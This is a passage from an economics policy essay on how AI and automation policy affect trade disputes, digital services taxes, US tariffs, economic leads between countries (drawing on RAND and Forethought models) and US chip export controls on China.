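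Enforcement could cause friction too. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to check the token count from outside, charge an average rate if that fails, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. Because American firms dominate cloud computing, many governments would need them to collect the tax, and Washington could press them not to cooperate. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that AI superpowers could veto token taxes.

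Economists at the International Monetary Fund conclude in *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) that broad taxes on consumption where it happens, such as value-added tax (VAT), would distort trade less than digital services taxes. A VAT applies equally to German and American suppliers, and to restaurant meals as well as software. But customers probably pay most of it, so it collects little of foreign AI companies' profits. It could still lead to trade conflict, because President Trump listed VAT among the foreign taxes he considered unfair in his February 2025 memorandum on reciprocal tariffs.

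### Taxing AI where companies host it

A government can instead tax data centres, either directly or by charging for the computing done there. The tax falls on companies within its own borders, so other governments have little reason to object, but those companies may leave. ITIF expects a US tax on compute to push investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide.

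The best available figure for this kind of effect comes from the corporate taxation chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026). According to Nairametrics' *IMF* (2026), when a country's corporate tax rate rises by 1 percentage point relative to other countries, foreign investment flowing into it falls by about 0.5 percent of output in total over three years. That is 5 billion dollars in an economy producing 1 trillion dollars a year. The IMF also found that this response has grown stronger. As new rules make it harder for multinationals to shift profits on paper, they have more reason to move the investment itself.

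Governments also respond to each other's tax cuts. CursDeGuvernare's *Analiză FMI* reports from the same chapter that a 1-point cut in tax rates abroad goes with a cut of about 0.4 points at home. Together, the two estimates give a rough picture of a tax race between two similar countries. If A cuts its rate by 1 point, B follows with 0.4, A answers with 0.16, and so on, until the cuts total about 1.2 points for A and 0.5 for B. A's advantage is then 0.7 points instead of 1, which would bring it extra investment worth about 0.36 percent of output instead of 0.5. Both governments also collect less on each unit of profit. On these figures, the race lowers tax rates but doesn't drive them to zero.

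Both estimates are averages for corporate taxes in general and may not hold for data centres. Data centres might respond more strongly to taxes than factories do, because a model running in one country can serve customers in another. They might respond less, because they need a lot of electricity, which not every low-tax country can supply.

The leader's low taxes can also hurt other countries. The IMF found that when major economies cut corporate taxes, output falls in the rest of the world, partly because capital moves to the country that made the cut. American tax breaks for AI investment could have this effect on Europe. But they don't charge European companies directly, as France's digital services tax charges Google, so the damage is less visible and harder to use as grounds for a tariff.

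People move abroad less readily than investments do, so a country can usually tax its resident shareholders more safely than its factories. The IMF's advice follows from this difference. The Rio Times' *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026) reports that the fund's economists recommend in a note that countries strengthen taxes on people's income from profits, interest and dividends and avoid blunt robot taxes. The fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, wrote in October that tax systems should neither "excessively favor or impede automation."

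This works best for a country where the shareholders live. According to the same note, shifting taxes from labour to company profits may replace only part of the lost revenue, and the shortfall is worst for countries that mainly use AI services. A country that is home to successful suppliers can tax their windfall profits without taxing foreign companies, as South Korea could with its memory-chip makers. A country that buys all its AI from abroad has few such profits to tax. It must largely choose between charging its own consumers more and taxing foreign companies, and the latter brings it into conflict with their governments.

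### Selling the surplus abroad

Automation policy can also affect other countries through exports, even if the government doesn't tax foreigners. The effect depends on who receives the income at home. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. Workers spend all of theirs at home, while owners spend or invest half of theirs there. Domestic demand is 60 + 20 = 80, and the country sells the other 20 abroad.

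| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Demand at home | Surplus sold abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| After automation | 150 | 60 | 90 | 105 | 45 |
| After automation, with 30 taxed from owners and paid to workers | 150 | 90 | 60 | 120 | 30 |

In a simplified example, output rises by half while wages stay flat, and the trade surplus more than doubles. Redistributing income at home reduces that surplus by a third. A country that automates fast and shares little of the income may therefore cause more trouble for foreign manufacturers than one that automates just as fast and shares more. In a real economy, exchange rates and interest rates would also adjust, which could shrink the surplus.

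Trade officials call the problem excess capacity, meaning that factories can make more than customers will buy at a price that covers costs. The research firm Rhodium Group found that signs of rapid expansion had spread across many more Chinese industries since 2021, when Beijing was trying to raise growth by supporting producers. This resembles the pattern in the table, though it began before today's AI systems were available.

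Protecting jobs can produce a surplus too. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Stewart (2016) said that China had built up so much industrial capacity partly to provide employment, much of it in state-owned companies. If a government keeps a steel mill open to save jobs, the surplus steel ends up on the world market, just as it would if the government had subsidised robots for the mill. Trading partners may object to either policy.

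Economists disagree about how much overcapacity explains trade imbalances. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington argues in a submission (FDD, 2026) that total overcapacity has only a limited effect on the US trade deficit, which depends mainly on government budgets and monetary policy. It wants the United States to act against specific illegal practices rather than overcapacity in general. Overcapacity can still hurt particular places, such as a town whose aluminium smelter has closed, but if the foundation is right, broad tariffs probably won't fix the deficit.

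### The disputes so far

Canada's 3 percent digital services tax applied retroactively to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada announced on 29 June that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Repeal was the easier choice because about three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, while the tax would have raised roughly 7 billion Canadian dollars over five years. The talks lasted only until October, when Trump broke them off again over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

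A year later, Trump extended the threat to all countries. On 26 June 2026 he wrote that any country with a digital services tax on American companies would face a 100 percent tariff on all its goods, and that this would override any trade deal. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, notes that only the day before, the EU had approved a deal capping most of its tariffs at 15 percent. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that more than a dozen countries had such taxes by then.

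It is uncertain whether Trump could carry out the threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled that emergency powers didn't allow his earlier "reciprocal" tariffs. The main remaining tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US trade representative impose tariffs in response to unfair practices, but only after an investigation, which takes months. The findings from 2021 might shorten the process for Austria, Spain and Britain.

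In November António Costa, president of the European Council, nonetheless revived the EU-wide tax, which the European Commission first proposed in 2018. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *U.S. Consumer Watchdog Slams Proposed European Digital Services Tax* (2026), a press release from an American group that opposes the tax, estimates that it would raise about 35 billion euros over seven years. That is 5 billion a year, whereas the EU sold the United States goods worth more than 500 billion euros in 2024. If a 100 percent tariff cost Europeans 100 billion a year in wages and profits (a made-up but plausible figure), the tax would be worth having only if they thought the chance of the tariff was below 5 percent.

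Some governments evidently think the risk is small, or don't want to give in. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* lists France, Spain, Italy and Denmark as supporters. Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant, and any one of them could block the tax because it needs unanimous agreement. A version limited to online advertising failed in 2019 for lack of agreement. EU leaders will discuss the budget again on 17 and 18 December.

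The July 2026 dispute was about regulation. According to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, Trump announced the investigation because the EU had fined American technology companies, and he said the fines were robbing them. The fines concerned the companies' business practices, not the replacement of workers by AI.

The largest case came on 25 November 2026, when the trade representative concluded that 14 economies had unreasonable policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity, and proposed tariffs on all of them. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) defines excess capacity as capacity that stays above what a market would produce, partly because of government policy. Highly automated private factories without government support wouldn't meet this definition, however much they exported. The table lists six of the cases, with rates from Crowell & Moring's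 *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026).

| Economy | Industries in the US findings | Proposed tariff | Other rate under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22, including steel, solar, robotics and semiconductors | Up to 20% | Up to 40% if China breaks its commitments |
| European Union | Cars, chemicals, pharmaceuticals | 15% | Up to 20% |
| South Korea | Cars, semiconductors, petrochemicals | Up to 15% | Up to 25% |
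| Switzerland | Pharmaceuticals, steel, chemicals | Up to 15% | Up to 20% |
| Bangladesh | Clothing | Up to 18% | Up to 20% |
| Vietnam | Textiles, clothing and footwear, ships, cement, electronics | Up to 35% | 20% with a trade agreement |

The actual increase would be smaller than these rates, because importers could subtract the tariffs that the United States imposed in July over forced labour. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination* (2026) estimates that the new tariffs would add 2.5 to 8 percentage points for most of the economies and up to 10 for China, 15 for India and 22.5 for Vietnam. The hearing begins on 25 January 2027, and the tariffs could follow soon after.

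China's commerce ministry had already rejected the charge in August. It argued that supply and demand never balance for long in a market economy, and a vice minister said countries worried about their competitiveness were using the issue to justify protectionism (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce issues paper on so-called "excess capacity"*). So far neither side seems to want an escalation. The 20 percent rate stays within the limit set by their truce, which expires on 10 January, and an American official said both were seeking stability (Stan 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*).

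### How much is due to AI

Very little of this trade conflict began with AI. The European Commission proposed its digital tax in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and the current version keeps almost the same thresholds. It covers online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, but not subscriptions to AI models. The American complaint about overcapacity is even older. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) quotes the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that leaders had recognised the problem since 2016.

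Automation also does not appear to have caused the November tariffs. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026), observers had expected the investigations since the Supreme Court ruling, because the administration wanted another legal basis for the same tariffs. The stated reason changed from a trade emergency to forced labour and excess capacity, but the overall level of tariffs stayed roughly where the president wanted it.

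These tariff rates depend much more on whether a country has a trade agreement with the United States than on its automation policy. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan would all face rates of about 15 percent, although their approaches to AI and labour vary a great deal. Bangladesh is on the list because of its clothing industry, which relies mostly on low-paid workers at sewing machines. One common complaint in the findings is that foreign governments protect workers too little, which is almost the opposite of accusing them of resisting automation.

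The case against China lists 22 industries, including robotics and semiconductors, so AI has a small direct part in it. Its indirect part may be larger, since better robots would let subsidised factories produce more with the same workforce. Nobody has measured how much of China's recent export growth comes from automation rather than from cheap loans, low wages or weak demand at home. Until someone does, it's reasonable to think that AI could worsen the dispute but has done little to cause it so far.

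Taxes could link automation policy to trade conflict directly. A country that passed a token tax to replace lost wage taxes would be taxing many of the American companies that digital services taxes already target, and for the reason France gives now, that they earn money from French customers and pay little tax there. Washington would probably threaten tariffs, as it has over digital services taxes, but the country would have more to lose by backing down. Canada gave up a tax that would have supplied well under 1 percent of its federal revenue, and the proposed EU tax would cover only about 2 percent of the EU's budget. If taxes on AI use paid for a fifth of a country's pensions and hospitals, its government would have a much stronger reason to refuse, and the United States would have to either drop the threat or impose the tariffs.

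## Does an early economic lead from AI grow or fade?

A government would find it harder to live with a rival that keeps pulling ahead than with a tariff on its steel, and many arguments about war and coercion assume that a lead in AI will last. The example of countries A and B kept both growth rates fixed, but B might catch up, or A might spend its new wealth on computing power and pull away faster.

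RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, models both an early lead that grows and one that fades. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. Whether the lead is growing matters more than its size, so a small but growing lead may be decisive when a large, shrinking one isn't. Such an advantage doesn't necessarily let the leader force other countries to obey it, because that also depends on things like nuclear weapons.

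### Four gaps that feed one another

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI the leader uses across its economy. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI, and the capital gap, k, covers all other machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much.

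When hardware is plentiful, the income gap, y, is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If x and z add up to 0.5, the leader's income is at first 42 percent higher than the follower's. Higher productivity then attracts investment until k also reaches 0.5, and the difference rises to 65 percent.

The gaps also change each other:

Yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

Yearly change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

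Yearly change in h = λh·h + μ·y

The λ terms describe how each gap would change on its own. A negative λ means that the follower closes the gap by copying, buying or building. At λx = −0.2, for example, a technology lead halves in about three and a half years. The other terms help the leader. β measures learning from use. A company whose AI runs in thousands of hospitals, for instance, gathers data that can improve that AI. ρ is the extra use that better AI attracts, and μ is how strongly a higher income feeds into more hardware. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, h replaces z in the equations for technology and income.

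### When a lead keeps growing

With plentiful hardware and a negative λx, the lead grows if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which better AI gets more use and more use makes it better. The right side is the strength of catch-up. The table shows what happens if both λs are −0.2 and the leader starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, which makes its income about 22 percent higher.

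| β and ρ | Leader's income relative to follower's after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | About 55,000 |

The last figure is absurd. It arises because the logarithm of the gap grows exponentially and nothing in these equations slows it down. In practice, hardware would run short long before then. RAND notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite size.

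A positive λx means that better AI speeds up research on the next AI by more than the follower can make up through copying. The right side of the condition is then negative, so the lead grows no matter how weak the other loops are. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead. The condition becomes

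βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx and λh both at −0.2, the lead grows only if β is above 0.6 when μ is 0.05, or above 0.2 when μ is 0.1. RAND's range for μ runs from 0.003, which represents worldwide spending at about its 2025 level, to 0.1, which represents a wartime mobilisation that puts about 10 percent of output into AI infrastructure. At 0.003, β would have to be above 13, but RAND's range for β stops at 1. So the lead grows through this loop only with spending on a scale that few governments have reached outside a major war.

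Slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't prevent it. If the gaps in technology and deployment are already widening and hardware is plentiful, the leader eventually gets ahead in factories too.

### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the right parameter values, RAND ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The simulations covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment. During the head start, the leader gets a boost, for example from better laboratories or looser rules, that later fades. At its strongest, the boost from a 24-month head start makes the leader about seven times as far along in a single dimension.

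| Head start and investment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of runs, almost regardless of how long the head start is. A longer head start mostly affects how far ahead the leader gets. In the third column, the leader's income is on average only about 30 percent higher after twenty years.

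A country that starts level with its rival would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for its economy to be a hundred times larger after twenty years. Even Korinek's fully automated economy would be only 18 times the size of country B's by then.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx and took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 reached it more slowly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only 2 reached it through learning from use alone.

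### Why these shares aren't probabilities

RAND drew λx from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so this choice made technology self-reinforcing in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and the lead grows in all of them. A range of −0.30 to 0.10 would have produced far more fading leads with the same equations.

The results are still useful if the two kinds of run are considered separately, because readers can then apply their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcement is. About 78 percent of the self-reinforcing runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. More than half of those 1,500 ended with the lead fading.

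| Chance that AI leads are self-reinforcing | Implied chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (RAND's sampling) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

This correction applies only to the most influential range. The table still uses RAND's ranges for everything else, including how strong the self-reinforcement is when it occurs.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also less well supported than it appears. RAND adapts an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research could speed up software progress three to six times. It takes a fourfold speed-up, assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the gain remains after copying, and gets 0.53. But this is the annual rate at which the gap would widen, whereas λx is that rate divided by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal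 only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate implies, and when it is smaller, more slowly.

RAND presents the simulations as showing what could happen, not as a forecast. They are better evidence about which feedback loops matter than about how likely a runaway lead is.

### Whether the follower can still stop it

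RAND then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, with the follower intervening once the leader's income was five times its own. Under the tougher of two policies, which RAND calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and hinders the leader's ability to expand its infrastructure. Under the milder policy, ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

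| Strength of the policy | Extreme gap avoided by denial: self-reinforcing runs | Denial: other runs | Containment: self-reinforcing runs | Containment: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% | 0.8% | 19% |

The 93 percent figure comes from just over 80 runs. Strong denial fails in most of the self-reinforcing runs because it lowers λx by only 0.06, while the average positive value in RAND's range is 0.25. These reductions are assumed, so the test shows how large an effect a policy would need, not the effect of any actual policy.

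The follower also needs some way to carry out the denial. If the United States leads, China could restrict minerals but not advanced chips. A follower that controls no chokepoint would have few options except sabotage. The leader is usually better placed to use denial, and would use it to keep its lead.

RAND also found that acting early helps more than acting forcefully. If the follower intervenes well before the gap is fivefold, strong denial prevents the extreme outcome in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs. But at that stage the follower can hardly know whether the lead is self-reinforcing or would have faded anyway. RAND warns against reading this as advice to act. A follower that believed the model might still intervene early, for much the same reason that a declining state in the bargaining model of war has to fight early.

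### If people are still needed

The model assumes that AI can replace any worker completely. An appendix relaxes this assumption. If a country adds 1 percent to its AI workforce, its total labour, human and AI together, rises by s percent, where

s = m^ε / (1 + m^ε)

Here m is the amount of AI work per unit of human work, and ε measures how easily one can replace the other. The value of ε is 1 for perfect substitutes, between 0 and 1 for imperfect ones, and negative if nothing can be done without both AI and people.

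| AI work per unit of human work (m) | Perfect substitutes (ε = 1) | Imperfect substitutes (ε = 0.5) | Each needs the other (ε = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

RAND concludes that imperfect substitution wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. This is reasonable if AI and people are still substitutes, because a deployment lead counts almost in full once AI does most of the work. In the last column, a deployment lead matters less and less because work that only people can do limits output.

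A self-reinforcing technology lead would survive even this, because in the model better technology raises the productivity of human workers as much as that of AI. That is a strong assumption, since better AI may help a nurse write up notes but doesn't help much with lifting a patient.

The model also leaves out trade between the two economies, so the follower can't rent the leader's AI or buy its cheap goods. RAND acknowledges that such trade could benefit both sides and might also give the follower less reason to develop its own AI. A hundredfold gap doesn't mean that the follower becomes poorer, because the model compares the two economies' incomes and doesn't measure whether the follower's people are better off than before.

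### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the same Tom Davidson, considers trade directly. It starts with an argument about growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. With AGI and robots, a country could spend its output on more machine workers, whose output could pay for still more. In the simplest version,

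Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, k is a constant and t is time in years. The growth rate is always k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster.

If k is 0.001, an economy of size 30 at first grows 3 percent a year and one of size 20 grows 2 percent. After twenty years they reach 75 and 33, and after thirty years 300 and 50. The larger economy starts 1.5 times as large as the smaller one and ends up 6 times as large, although both follow the same rule. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5.

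The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's weight in the world economy rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

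No country makes everything it needs, and a leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate much of the chip industry. Davidson suggests that even a fall in output to a third of its previous level might be worth accepting if the economy then doubled every year. This assumes that the leader could rebuild the missing industries quickly, which is a large part of the dispute.

The objection he finds most convincing is that technology spreads, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who rent a model can train their own on its answers, and engineers can take apart a robot to see how it works. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories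 and workers are there. A German manufacturer might use American AI to design robots and build them in Germany, where the German government could tax them.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. He thinks this is most likely to happen through a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, since restrictions on AI chips already point in that direction. On this account, a leader that trades freely probably won't dominate. The restrictions it would need to dominate would look hostile to the countries they excluded and give those rivals early warning.

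Copying may be too slow to help, however. If AI sped up the leader's research a hundredfold, the leader would make as much progress as now takes a century in the year it took foreign engineers to take apart and reproduce one of its products. Even a rival whose own AI was only six months behind would trail by what is now fifty years of progress. Leaks might also become rarer once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets.

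This reply is strong if the follower has only human engineers. If it also has good AI, whether its own or rented, it can copy faster too, and it starts with more clues than the inventor had. The burst of software progress would have to slow eventually, and factories and robots take time to build, so a follower that caught up in software during those years could still compete. Companies that own scarce parts of the supply chain, such as ASML, could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait for one from the runner-up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the leader can use a software lead of a few months to gain most of the world's factories before others have equally good AI.

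Davidson adds a political obstacle. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries invited to join a dominant bloc might consider whether they would be excluded next. He doubts this concern would stop a bloc with a common ideology or a single country, whose government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

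### What it costs to be late

A follower can also fall behind without any runaway loop, simply by adopting the same technology later. Assume that AI eventually raises growth in every country from 2 percent to some higher rate, g, and that the follower's rise begins D years after the leader's. Once both have finished the change, the leader's income has grown relative to the follower's by a factor of

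((1 + g) / 1.02)^D

It doesn't matter how long the change takes, as long as it takes equally long in both countries.

| Growth after automation (g) | 5 years late | 10 years late | 15 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 18% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The income gap opens during the change and then stays the same in percentage terms, since both economies end up growing at the same rate. At 18 percent growth, each year of delay permanently lowers the follower's income by about 14 percent. The faster the growth from the technology, the more income the follower loses from the same delay.

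Poor countries have several reasons to automate later than rich ones. A robot that costs 30,000 dollars a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns 60,000 and loses money if the worker earns 3,000. Borrowing is also more expensive in poor countries, and electricity is often less reliable. The *Global Automation Atlas* classifies 18,797 tasks in 124 economies by whether current technology could take over a worthwhile part of the work under local conditions. The share of tasks where it could ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income economies, 43 percent of all tasks would be exposed to automation under American conditions but aren't under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income economies. A language model did the classifying, but its country-specific scores were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology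 was in 11 of the 12 countries tested.

Judging by history, the calculation may be too favorable to followers, because a country that never completes the change falls further behind every year. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over the past two centuries new technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Electricity is still scarce in parts of the world more than a century after it spread through American cities.

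The calculation could be too pessimistic about followers for two reasons. They could import cheap goods and medicines made by the leader's machines, so their living standards would rise by more than their own output. Expert advice from AI could also shorten the delay.

### What the figures show so far

Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of AI use across countries, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI tool. The table combines figures from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and its next quarterly report (Microsoft, 2026) with second-quarter figures from *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), a story by the Spanish news agency EFE. The Global North roughly means richer countries, and the Global South poorer ones.

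| | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. The logarithm of the ratio, which is how RAND's model expresses gaps, was 0.56 in late 2025 and 0.58 in mid-2026. The lead is neither fading nor growing quickly, though three readings in less than a year can't establish a trend.

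Counting users is also a crude way to measure automation. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a firm that uses AI agents to do its accounting. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the second-quarter figures, notes that they don't measure a country's AI skills or its companies' investment. Microsoft expects China's figure in particular to rise when its next report covers more AI services, so the current numbers are a poor basis for comparing China with the United States.

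Countries' rankings in AI use don't follow their automation policies. In the first quarter, 47.8 percent of working-age people in France used AI, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States, although French law makes it much harder to dismiss workers. The United States ranked 21st in both quarters. A country can protect jobs and still take up AI tools quickly, at least while most people use them as assistants.

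According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 came to more than 470 billion dollars in the United States and about 50 billion in the European Union. If leads grow mainly through hardware, that ninefold difference matters more than how many people use chatbots. The council also notes that the EU's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. Most of that fall came before generative AI, so AI can't be its main cause.

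The council's paper names the Great Divergence in its title, but its estimates of AI's effects on output are mostly modest.

| Estimate | Rise in output | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 10 years |

For comparison, the council cites an estimate that the computer and internet revolution raised US output by about 14 percent. If the leader got the whole 45 percent and the follower got nothing, the leader would pull ahead by a factor of 1.45 over ten years, and by a factor of 2.1 over twenty if the same thing happened again. That would be a large shift between great powers, but far less than a hundredfold.

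All these estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human work. The council mentions the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that output would grow by 45 percent a year if machines could do everything people do. A country growing that fast would open a hundredfold gap with a rival growing at 2 percent in about 13 years. But the paper's analysis excludes AGI, the case most likely to cause a second Great Divergence.

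The clearest measured effect on growth so far comes from building AI rather than using it. The council reports that AI-related investment added 1.3 percent, at an annual rate, to US output in the first half of 2025. This doesn't rule out the lowest estimates in the table, though the council says it seems to. The investment figure counts spending on things like data centres and equipment, as the council itself notes, while the estimates are of AI's effect on productivity once it is running. Investment spending can raise output in the short term even if nobody uses what is built.

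The council is also too quick to credit AI cooperation with economic growth. It finds that the economies in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7. The partnership began only in December 2025, so it can't have caused that growth.

The measurements suggest a wide gap between rich and poor countries in how much work they could automate, and a much smaller one between the United States and China. China has the highest share of exposed tasks of any country in the *Global Automation Atlas*. If automation speeds up growth as in the late-adoption table, the countries that fall furthest behind will probably be poor ones, which have the least power to threaten the leader. A lasting gap between the United States and China would require something more, such as self-reinforcing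 AI research or a successful effort by one to hold the other back.

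## What have restrictions on AI chips achieved?

The United States has used chip controls to try to hold China back in AI since October 2022. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether a leading country can slow a rival. The controls mainly aim to weaken China rather than change its policies, and American officials have never named a concession that would end them. The controls are therefore much better evidence about whether withholding compute slows a large country than about whether it forces one to change its policies.

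### From a ban to an offer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In a later account in the Federal Register, it cited military and police uses of AI, such as electronic warfare, radar and mass surveillance. In 2023 it extended the restriction to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the extension still applied.

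Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but apparently they could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced American chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly this way. The two companies probably preferred Southeast Asian data centres to American ones because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily at home.

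In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tried to control AI chips worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that it required licences, sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but days before then the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until its formal rescission eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, although many accounts date the rescission to May 2025.

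The administration then loosened the older controls too. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, the predecessor of its flagship. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that the decision rested partly on claims about how fast the Chinese company Huawei was improving its own chips. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, objected that Huawei had obtained its best chip illegally through shell companies and would do worse once it had to rely on Chinese factories.

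BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications, subject to several conditions. The exporter had to show that no American customer would wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. The exporter could ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States.

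The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Chinese companies had asked for 3.4 million. Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as linked to China's military. Shipments to China were capped at 50 percent of American sales of the same products, so shipping all 879,000 would have required American sales of about 1.76 million.

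Hardly any of these chips reached China. By May about ten companies had permission to buy them, but none had received a delivery. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Jordamøn (2026) explains in *Two Can Play at That Game* that Chinese customs officers received orders in January to block the H200. Beijing wanted firms to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while Washington required the H200s to stay in China, so few buyers could satisfy both governments.

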